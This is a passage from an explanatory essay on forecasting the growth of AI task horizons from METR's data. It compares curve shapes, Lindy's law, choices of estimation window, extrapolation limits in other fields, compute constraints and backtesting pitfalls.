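The same numbers show that the early models had little effect on the fit. METR's original estimate for o1 in December 2024 was 39 minutes. To reach two hours by June, with a ceiling of four hours, the S-curve must have started with a doubling time of about 11 weeks. Extended back to March 2023, the curve would give GPT-4 a task horizon of around ten seconds, while METR's estimate is about four minutes. The curve had the smallest error in the table, but it was wrong about both the years before its main data and the months after.

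The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast was similar to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Observations before then were about equally probable under both forecasts (the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, was close to 1), so they give little reason to favour either. This includes Claude Opus 4.6, which was well above both forecasts.

The later evidence counts against a plateau, but it is limited. METR's original line reaches about four hours in June 2026. At that point the reasoning component is halfway to its ceiling and base ability has little growth left, so the two-part model should level off at around ten hours. By November, leading models could reportedly complete tasks of about a working week, which is about four times as long. METR's line was also too low, at about seven hours, but a steeper exponential could fit the result better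 than a plateau at ten hours. Ge and colleagues made the plateau conditional on there being no further breakthrough, so a defender could keep the model by adding a third component. Unless a breakthrough can be recognised by something other than its effect on task horizons, no result would count against the model.

Astral Codex Ten lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted an S-curve's slowdown too early, ahead of official solar power forecasts and UN birth-rate projections, which repeatedly predicted that long-running trends would level off. The examples show that the timing of a slowdown can be unpredictable even when the slowdown is inevitable. But the comparison treats the paper as more of a forecast than it was meant to be. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They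 considered continued exponential growth plausible and called for using later data to judge which models had forecast better. However, they also made a stronger claim that the data did not support, that the increase "is not exponential" but levelling off or possibly linear.

### Four growth shapes and nearly the same fit

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, made a fairer comparison by fitting every shape to the same data with the same method. Moss used item response theory, a model from educational testing that estimates each examinee's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the examinees are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. In the model, a task's difficulty increases with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, plus a random amount for each task. Moss assumed four different shapes for the growth of ability over time.

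A straight line in ability means exponential growth in task horizons. A quadratic curve means superexponential growth, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. Moss compared the four shapes by how well they predicted observations left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about six points, and Moss treats them as fitting equally well. The table shows the mean date, with a 95% interval, at which each shape reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year length matters because Moss associates it with the AI Futures Project's forecast of an AI that can automate coding.

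| Growth in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

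The mean dates for the first three shapes span 10 months for one-month tasks and 31 months for 125-year tasks. The saturating curve fits nearly the same but almost never reaches either length, so including it makes the disagreement far larger. Each interval assumes that its own shape is correct, so none covers the uncertainty about the shape. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the shape is correct, because the model treats METR's task lengths as exact.

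Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about it.

METR's Thomas Kwa, lead author on the original paper, replied that Moss's main analysis left out METR's earlier models. He expected a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law to fit the full record best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, so the longer record didn't settle which curve was best. The older models also produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well, because the growth rate seems to have changed. Partly for this reason, Moss considers the recent data a better basis for forecasts.

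In a follow-up, Korenblit fitted a line with one bend. The fit placed the bend in early 2024, with ability growing more than seven times as fast afterwards. Korenblit also weighted the bent and straight lines so that their combination predicted as well as possible, and the bent line got 64% of the weight. That mildly favors the bent line, but it doesn't mean there is a 64% probability that the trend broke. A bend also differs from superexponential growth, because the growth rate could stay constant after the bend.

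Moss and METR's statisticians disagreed more about the 80% task horizon. Moss first claimed that METR had overstated this horizon about tenfold by considering only tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Kwa replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks, and Moss accepted that this explanation was wrong. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the difference came from the tasks without measured human times, which included about 25 of the 30 longest. The missing times also affect the choice of growth shape.

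The choice of scale can also change a curve's apparent shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than their baseline, a version of METR's method.

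Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that task horizons have grown exponentially, but their result affects how to interpret a change in the growth rate. The leading models crossed the easy part of the scale between GPT-4's release in 2023 and o1's at the end of 2024, so part of the faster growth after early 2024 may reflect the scale. The scale can't explain the growth from half an hour to 12 hours since o1, because that growth was on the harder part.

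### How much weight to give superexponential growth

Superexponential growth is as hard to detect early as a ceiling. Suppose the first doubling of the task horizon takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After two doublings, this curve is only three weeks ahead of an exponential with a constant 207-day doubling time. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the superexponential curve reaches one-month tasks in 2.8 years, compared with 3.7 for the exponential, and 125-year tasks in 4.7 years, compared with 9.7. Its doubling times add up to 207/(1 − 0.9) = 2,070 days, so the task horizon would be infinite after 5.7 years.

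Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued after the release of GPT-5 that superexponential fits to METR's measurements deserve less than 5% weight. He thinks growth may well become superexponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research. But he argues that the existing measurements provide almost no evidence about when that would happen, and that extending their recent acceleration gives a poor forecast.

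Hilton mainly argues that the acceleration has a temporary cause. The recent models were the first to get large amounts of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and developers could increase the computing power for it quickly because they had started from so little. Once this training costs about as much as the older kinds, its computing power will have to grow at their slower rate. Another technique could produce another burst of progress, but the size of this one doesn't indicate how often bursts occur. He also thought AI was then contributing too little to AI research to explain the faster trend.

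He also has a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. An AI that works on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, task horizons should too. This argument holds only if a task's length for an AI is roughly proportional to its length for a person, which Hilton later called speculative.

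One of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed about the data. The project's original forecast had given superexponential and exponential growth equal weight for conceptual reasons. The project expects AI systems to acquire the general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that let people carry out projects of any length. The forecaster found it implausible that going from one million to ten million years of work would take as much additional computing power as going from one hour to ten. He argued that someone who can make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any new skills to continue.

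Hilton doubted that any such skill exists. He argued that a ten-million-year project could be much harder than ten separate million-year projects because somebody has to combine the results. He compared the argument to saying that chess programs should improve ever faster once they understand tactics, which hasn't happened. The forecaster answered that very strong chess programs may be near the limits of the game, while a million-year task is closer to the level of a top human. Neither had measurements for tasks anywhere near this long, so their disagreement rested on intuition.

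A stronger argument is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have no upper limit on its task horizon at that rate. METR's January note calls this a good argument for eventual superexponential growth. If such an AI ever exists, task horizons must become infinite in a finite time, which exponential growth cannot achieve.

Hilton objects that even an excellent system has some chance of error. If an AI succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks, it completes ten in a row about 90% of the time and 69 in a row about half the time. Its 50% task horizon would then be around 69 million years, which is still finite. If the risk of failure per hour is constant throughout a task, doubling the task horizon requires halving that risk, and the halving could continue at a steady pace forever. The AI Futures forecaster called this the main argument against an infinite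 horizon, though he still found it strange that the most capable possible AI would almost always fail at some very long task.

The shape of the curve depends partly on whether the measure compares AI with perfection or with people, who also fail at many long tasks. By METR's method, its own contractors would have a task horizon of about an hour and a half, a figure Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because many contractors gave up early. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that task horizons grow towards infinity if the standard is human reliability, while METR's fixed success rates probably give exponential growth. The figure in the title is about 840,000 years, which shows how unstable a relative measure becomes when an AI's success rate declines about as slowly as a person's as tasks get longer. METR's measure is more useful for forecasting, and the case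 for superexponential growth is weaker under that measure.

Hilton has since pointed to evidence that could change his mind. Noam Brown of OpenAI had observed that AI progressed from solving mathematics problems that take an expert five seconds to ones that take one minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes, or about tenfold a year. On that trend, Brown expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in perhaps 2028, and he says it did so much sooner. Hilton wants a careful study before he accepts that growth was superexponential, because laboratories announce their systems' successes but not their failures. He notes that Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability didn't accelerate over the same period, although he thinks human task lengths could accelerate even if the index didn't. Human times are also hard to define for problems that no one can routinely solve.

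With Moss's mean dates, raising the weight on quadratic growth from 5% to 50%, and giving the rest to linear growth, moves the average date 14 months earlier for 125-year tasks but changes it by less than five months for one-month tasks. One parameter in the AI Futures Project's model sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. METR reports that changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder to anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

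Results since then don't resolve the dispute. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, task horizons doubled about every three and a half months. From Claude Opus 4.6 to the horizon of one working week reported in November 2026, they doubled about every five months, which looks like a slowdown. But if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling times were about six months and then about three months, which looks superexponential.

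## Choosing how far ahead to forecast

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can still decide how far to extend it. The choice depends first on how long the user needs to prepare. A government that takes four years to train inspectors, for example, needs a forecast at least four years ahead. The length of the record also matters because it limits how well anyone can estimate the trend. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, error in the estimated slope adds more uncertainty than accumulated noise does. The trend may end before the forecast date, and inputs such as computing power may not be able to keep growing at the same rate.

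Needing a forecast four years ahead doesn't make it more accurate, so lead time often conflicts with the other considerations. Those can also conflict with each other. METR's record covered seven years in 2026, which might support a forecast of several years, but less than three years of it are relevant if the pace changed in 2024. Meanwhile, computing power might be able to keep growing until about 2030, regardless of how long the record is.

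### How long a trend of unknown cause lasts

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It applies when nobody understands what keeps the thing going. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner.

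The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a version of the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that an observer is equally likely to encounter something at any point in its lifetime. If its age is *a* and its total lifetime is *T*, the fraction *a*/*T* is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the thing to last more than *x* years longer, *T* must exceed *a* + *x*, so *a*/*T* must be below *a*/(*a* + *x*). The probability of that is

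P(lasts more than *x* years longer) = *a*/(*a* + *x*).

The geyser that erupted ten minutes ago has a 1 − 10/70, or 86%, chance of erupting again within an hour. Gott's own example was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. By the same reasoning, it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI progress, dating the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Setting *a*/(*a* + *x*) to one half gives *x* = *a*, so the *median* remaining life is seven years. The mean is infinite, because the formula assigns so much probability to extremely long lifetimes that the average grows without limit. Astral Codex Ten sometimes calls the seven years an average, but a mean of seven years would give a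 different result. Squaring *a*/(*a* + *x*) gives a similar distribution with that mean, but its median is only 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

Gott's formula can also set a forecast horizon. If a forecaster wants an 80% chance that the trend will last until the forecast comes due, the horizon can be at most a quarter of the trend's age, or 21 months for a seven-year trend. For a 90% chance, it can be at most a ninth, or about nine months. METR's original forecast of month-long tasks reached a little over four years beyond a six-year record. The formula gives a 41% chance of a trend break before that forecast's central date, whereas METR's sensitivity analysis assumed no break.

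These numbers depend on when the trend began. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice and also mentions 2017, which it gives as the date of GPT-1. OpenAI actually released GPT-1 in 2018, but Google researchers published the design behind it in 2017. Later dates are at least as defensible for METR's trend, since Korenblit's fit has a bend in early 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
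|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 years | 3 years | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

To choose the start date, the forecaster has to decide which changes count as trend breaks, which is much of what the rule was meant to determine. The rule also doesn't specify what happens after a break. The 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up, so it is not the probability of a plateau.

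Gott's rule assumes that an observer knows nothing about typical lifetimes. The physicist Carlton Caves objected to this assumption in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2000), arguing that such knowledge should usually override the rule. He offered to bet Gott that particular elderly dogs wouldn't live to twice their current ages. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of doing so, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would take Caves's side. The rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, which is doubtful for AI trends. People tend to notice a trend after it has produced a long straight line, and METR constructed its record in 2025, when the trend already spanned six years.

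Astral Codex Ten accepts that knowledge of causes takes precedence over Lindy's law. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible can forecast an epidemic's peak without the law. AI is an intermediate case, because forecasters know a good deal about the cost of data centres but much less about why larger models keep getting better. Astral Codex Ten therefore asks anyone who predicts an early plateau to either provide a causal model or accept the Lindy estimate. The same applies to anyone who predicts that the trend will continue for decades, since Lindy's law gives a seven-year trend only a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years.

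### Which part of the record to fit

A forecaster who expects the trend to continue still has to decide which years to estimate it from. In March 2025 the choice seemed to matter little, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without the single-step tasks, was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Ten months later, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and gave very different rates for different periods.

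The last column below starts from the new estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and extends each rate on the new tasks to 167 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(10,020/320), or about five doublings, counted from the model's release in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | Mid-2028 |
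| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | Early 2027 |

The choice of period changes the forecast date by about 18 months, while the range of METR's 95% confidence interval for the rate since 2023, 107 to 161 days, changes it by about nine months. METR gave no interval for the rate since 2024. The rate since 2019 combines both task sets, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks.

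How far ahead to forecast matters more than most of the technical disputes about how to measure task horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and including people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised task horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

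Changing the tasks had a larger effect. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, though it considers the new set better overall. That leaves some doubt about how much of the apparent acceleration comes from the models.

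A short window is also sensitive to where it starts. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. METR's figure for all models since 2024 on the old tasks is shorter than both, at 109 days. Later models explain some of the difference, but the starting point probably contributes too. On METR's old set-up, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a task horizon of 9.2 minutes, barely longer than the 8.5 minutes of a GPT-4 version from the previous November. A window that starts with the 2024 models leaves out those six months of slow growth.

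Part of that window also covers tasks of two to 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found doublings in task length to be easy. A forecaster who extends the window's rate to month-long tasks assumes that later doublings will be equally easy.

The newest model, at the other end of the window, often has the least certain measurement. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. If METR's estimate for the newest model were double the true value, a trend calculated from the first and last values would be too high by half a doubling a year over a two-year window, but by only a seventh of a doubling a year over a seven-year window.

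### When to discard the older data

The random-walk model gives a simple condition for when the older data are worth keeping. Suppose progress ran at one rate for *m*₁ years and then changed by Δ doublings a year for the latest *m*₂ years. An estimate from the recent years alone has a variance of *K*²/*m*₂, where *K* is the yearly noise. Using the whole record reduces the variance to *K*²/(*m*₁ + *m*₂), but it also pulls the estimate towards the old rate by Δ*m*₁/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Adding the square of that bias to the variance and comparing the two totals shows that the whole record gives the smaller expected squared error when

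|Δ| < *K*√(1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂).

The forecast horizon doesn't appear in this condition because a longer horizon magnifies the bias and the noise in the estimated rate equally. In this model, the best window for a one-year forecast is therefore also the best for a ten-year forecast. That would change if the new rate were likely to be temporary.

GPT-4's release in March 2023 is a natural place to divide METR's data. In the 4.1 years before it, task horizons grew from GPT-2's two seconds to 3.5 minutes, or 1.6 doublings a year. In the 2.7 years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, they grew by 2.4 doublings a year, a difference of about 0.8. The square root in the condition is 0.78, and multiplying it by the yearly noise gives the threshold. If the noise is half a doubling, the threshold is 0.4 and the forecaster should discard the older data. With noise of 0.8 doublings, the threshold is 0.6, which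 still slightly favors the recent data. With noise of 1.4, the highest estimate from Farmer and Lafond's pattern, the threshold is 1.1 and the whole record is better.

In practice the forecaster has only an estimate of Δ, with a standard error equal to the threshold. With noise of 0.8 doublings, the observed change is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence that the underlying rate changed. If the forecaster searched the record for the dividing point where the change looked most striking, the change will also seem more significant than it is. The forecaster can also keep just part of the earlier data. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (2007) that including some data from before a break can reduce forecast error even when the break is real.

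Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how much the result depends on which years are used to estimate the growth rate. She used the rate since 2019 to get a trend figure of just under 20 hours for the end of 2026. The rate since 2023 would have given about 26 hours, and the rate since 2024 about 62, using the same starting model and the old tasks. Cotra put a 20% chance on anything above about 40 hours, so a forecaster who trusted the shortest window would have thought her upper range was too low.

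Results from November 2026 allow a rough comparison. From a starting point of 320 minutes in November 2025, the growth rates since 2019, 2023 and 2024 on the new tasks predict 19, 37 and 93 hours, respectively. Faisal's second-hand report of about a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the prediction from the rate since 2023 and implies a doubling time of about 126 days. But the figure comes from a newer task set, and the doubling time depends on when the model came out. If it came out three months before November, the doubling time is 94 days, close to the rate since 2024. The rate since 2019 is too slow in both cases.

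METR's public chart can't settle this. As of September 2026, the latest addition to METR's list, from May, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks used for the chart.

If we start again from 40 hours in November 2026, month-long tasks are about two doublings away. The three rates now give May 2027, August 2027 and the end of 2027, a spread of seven months instead of 18. The forecasts disagree much less because the target is closer, but the growth rate is still uncertain.

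### Explicit limits in other fields

Drug companies face a similar problem when they want to sell a medicine with a two-year shelf life before they have stored it for two years. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the industry, set limits for this in its guideline Q1E, *Evaluation for Stability Data* (2003). In the most favourable case, a company could propose a shelf life up to twice as long as the period covered by its long-term data, but no more than 12 months beyond that period. Twelve months of data could therefore support a shelf life of 24 months, and 24 months of data could support 36.

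Companies also store samples at higher humidity and temperature, typically 40°C instead of 25°C, to speed up the chemical reactions that spoil a medicine. If those samples deteriorate significantly, the guideline reduces or removes the permitted extrapolation. The company must also keep testing samples under normal conditions to confirm the proposed shelf life.

Engineers extrapolate further when they estimate how long metal parts in power plants will last. Under a steady load at high temperature, metal slowly stretches (*creep*) and eventually breaks (*creep rupture*). Designers often need to know the stress that a steel can withstand for 100,000 hours, about 11 years. Guidance from the European Creep Collaborative Committee generally limits ordinary extrapolation to three times the duration of the longest tests, so a 100,000-hour estimate needs tests of about 33,000 hours.

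Physical theory makes such a long extrapolation reasonable. A common method, the Larson–Miller relation, assumes that a steel under a given stress ruptures at a fixed value of *T*(*C* + log₁₀ *t*), where *T* is the absolute temperature, *t* is the time in hours and *C* is a constant, often about 20. A steel that would last 100,000 hours at 600°C should then last only about 4,400 hours at 650°C, so six months of testing at the higher temperature can replace 11 years at the lower one. The method fails if the steel's internal structure changes during long service in a way that short, hot tests don't reproduce. That risk is one reason to limit extrapolation even when the fit is good.

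In *Six Rules for Effective Forecasting* (2007), the forecaster Paul Saffo recommended that forecasters in many fields look back at least twice as far as they look forward. He reasoned that a short stretch of history can look like a straight line, while a longer one is more likely to show earlier turning points. He based the factor of two on experience rather than measured forecast errors.

| Rule | Longest forecast horizon | With a seven-year record |
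|---|---|---|
| Shelf life, most favourable case | Length of the record, up to 12 months | 1 year |
| Lindy's law, 80% chance of survival | A quarter of the trend's age | 1¾ years |
| Saffo | Half the history examined | 3½ years |
| Creep rupture | Twice the longest test | 14 years |

The creep-rupture ratio is the most permissive limit, and it has the strongest physical theory and accelerated tests behind it. AI forecasting has neither, so the ratio does not support a 14-year forecast of task horizons. The closest equivalent to an accelerated test may be early access to unreleased models, but that shows only what companies have already built and might release within months. The 12-month cap on shelf life partly reflects the harm that a spoiled medicine could do, and a forecast that governments use to prepare for several possibilities poses no directly equivalent risk. Saffo's ratio is easier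 to apply to AI because it assumes little, but it is the least tested.

### Reasoning from inputs and task difficulty

A forecaster can extrapolate from past capabilities, or ask how hard a task is and when developers will have the resources to automate it. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the second approach is better for forecasts more than a few years ahead. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. But he objects to using it for tasks that AI can't yet do at all, which he expects to account for most of AI's future economic value.

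His evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as an improved version of the AI of the time. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at work that a programmer could specify in explicit rules, and deep learning soon overturned that assumption. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do, which included none of the abilities that seemed most important in 2025, such as programming and answering questions.

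Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu combined estimates that language models could affect about 20% of work, that automating 23% of that work would be worth the cost, and that automation would cut the cost of the automated work by about 15%. Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6% of all work, and a 15% cost saving raises productivity on that work by about 17.6%, for a total gain of about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for "LLMs, but better", though not for what AI might be able to do after ten years.

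These cases show that current abilities are a poor guide to which abilities come next. They are weaker evidence that reasoning from difficulty gives accurate dates, because Erdil doesn't list comparable failures of that method. His best-known example of the method is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, a date that hasn't arrived yet.

Erdil's own calculation starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do everything people do. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over roughly a billion seconds (30 years). AI training runs had passed that total about two years before he wrote. He concludes that developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

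To estimate when developers might find one, Erdil assumes that the search will require more computing power than the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations he estimates have already been used, but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper limit based on evolution. He gives each tenfold increase in that range the same probability. If cumulative computing power grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will search three of the 15 to 19 remaining factors of ten, which gives a probability of 16% to 20%. Erdil uses 20%, then halves it to 10% because the model may be wrong. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher, since developers can compensate for a worse algorithm by using more computing power elsewhere.

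This calculation replaces the assumption that a trend continues with an assumption about how much search remains. With 10³⁰ already used, lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the probability from 20% to 30%. Assigning equal probability to every tenfold increase also reflects ignorance about the scale of the problem, much as Lindy's law does for the lifetime of a trend. But the method does use an input, computing power, that people can measure and forecast separately, and its result can change if that input grows faster or slower than expected.

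Limits on computing power can restrict how far ahead we can forecast. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether electric power, chip production, data or delays inside the hardware would stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chips were the tightest constraints. Five more years at the same pace would require a further thousandfold increase, so a forecast for 2035 can't simply assume that computing power will keep growing as before.

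If task horizons grow in proportion to computing power, as in Hilton's speculative argument, then a fourfold increase in computing power each year would double task horizons every six months. That is close to METR's rate since 2019, though the calculation ignores improvements in algorithms. If growth in computing power then slowed to one doubling a year, task horizons would also double once a year. All three of METR's rates reach month-long tasks before 2030, and the slowdown would come too late to affect those forecasts. Moss's linear projection reaches 125-year tasks in July 2032, so it depends on growth in inputs beyond the period Sevilla and colleagues examined.

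Growth in an input can also slow before the input reaches a physical limit. Hilton expected this to happen with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the resulting slowdown in the growth of task horizons will probably come in 2026 or 2027. The November 2026 result implies a doubling time of about 126 days, which is longer than 89 days and so fits this prediction, but it is weak support because the model's release date is uncertain.

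METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and found that an internal index of the company's models' capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to the use of AI in research.

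Naam gives two reasons for caution. Part of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the leading models, and an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speedup. Their result doesn't directly contradict METR's statement about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. But how far ahead to forecast depends on whether spending or AI caused the speedup. If spending did, the faster pace can last only as long as spending keeps accelerating, whereas if AI did, better models could sustain the pace by doing more of the research. And if the trend really did change in October 2025, the new trend had lasted only about a year, so Lindy's law would give it a two-thirds chance of ending within two years.

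### Decisions that can't wait for a better record

A government planning four years ahead at the end of 2026 can't be sure whether the trend will last or how fast it will be. By Lindy's law, a seven-year trend has an 88% chance of lasting one more year and a 64% chance of lasting four. Even if it lasts, doubling times of 89 and 196 days give task horizons that differ by a factor of about five after one year and more than 500 after four.

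*Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 response to METR's findings at Anthropic, recommends planning for more than one timeline. It puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It therefore rejects plans that assume this will happen later, as well as plans that rely on decisive events in 2027 and have no fallback if progress takes longer. Planners can follow this advice without knowing the correct growth rate, but they need an idea of which dates are plausible, and a forecaster who reports only one fitted line leaves out most of that range.

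Some long-term decisions can also be divided into shorter ones. A government that needs four years to train inspectors could commit to the first year's recruitment now and decide on later expansion after another year of measurements. The first commitment would still depend on a four-year forecast, since there is little reason to begin if the inspectors will never be needed, but a mistake would cost less. A decision to build a power station for AI data centres is harder to divide, because much of the money is committed before later measurements are available.

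## Comparing forecasting methods by backtest

Planners who want a range of plausible dates need evidence about which forecasting methods work. They can get it from a backtest, in which a tester picks a past date, fits each method only to data from before that date, and scores the predictions against what happened next.

### Moving the forecast date

The result of a backtest with a single cutoff depends heavily on whether the following year was unusual, so testers repeat the backtest from many dates. With yearly data from 2019 to 2026, they might fit each method to the data through 2022 and predict 2023, then add the 2023 data and predict 2024, and so on through 2026.

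This is an *expanding window*, because each fit uses all the data up to its cutoff. A *fixed window* drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one, as Farmer and Lafond did in their backtest of 53 technologies. Fixed-window forecasts adapt sooner after a trend break, and each uses the same amount of data. Backtests of AI trends mostly use expanding windows because the records are too short to discard any data.

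A backtest has to fit each method only to data from before the period it forecasts. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* instead removes a random 20% of the data points, a few thousand times, and counts how often a line with one bend fits the rest better than a straight line, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The bent line clearly does better, which shows that the bend doesn't depend on a few points. But nearly every fit includes AI models from both sides of the bend, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

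The choice of error measure can determine which method performs better in a backtest. Suppose one method misses four outcomes by 2, 2, 2 and 10 points, and another misses each of them by 5. The first has the smaller average error, 4 points against 5. The second has the smaller root-mean-square error, 5 points against 5.3, because squaring the errors gives more weight to the first method's 10-point miss.

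Benchmark scores are also harder to compare because they can't exceed 100%. A six-point gain from 50% to 56% removes about an eighth of a model's failures, while one from 81% to 87% removes almost a third. Forecast errors also shrink near the ceiling because scores have little room left to rise. Comparing each error with that of a baseline, such as a forecast of no change, helps show whether the method was accurate or the target was easy to predict.

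### Keeping out later knowledge

Information from after the cutoff often gets into a backtest, a problem called *leakage*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways this happens when researchers test AI models as forecasters. A backtest in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. A forecaster could deduce at least 3.8% of the answers in one published set of questions this way, and at least 10% in another.

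The same mistake is easy to make in backtests of AI milestones. If a tester in 2026 scores methods only on how well they dated milestones that AI has already reached, every correct date is 2026 or earlier. The test leaves out milestones that people expected by 2026 but that AI hasn't reached, so it favours whichever method predicts the fastest progress.

Revisions to old data are another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, so many databases no longer contain the figures investors saw at the time. Measures of AI capabilities change too. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets. One doubling of the task horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new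 one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecast that predicted the old measure perfectly would therefore appear to underestimate the rate of progress by about 17% when scored on the new one.

The hardest leakage to remove is the testers' own knowledge of what happened later. Even if they fit curves only to data through 2023, they choose which curves to try knowing that progress sped up in 2024.

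### From computing power to benchmark scores

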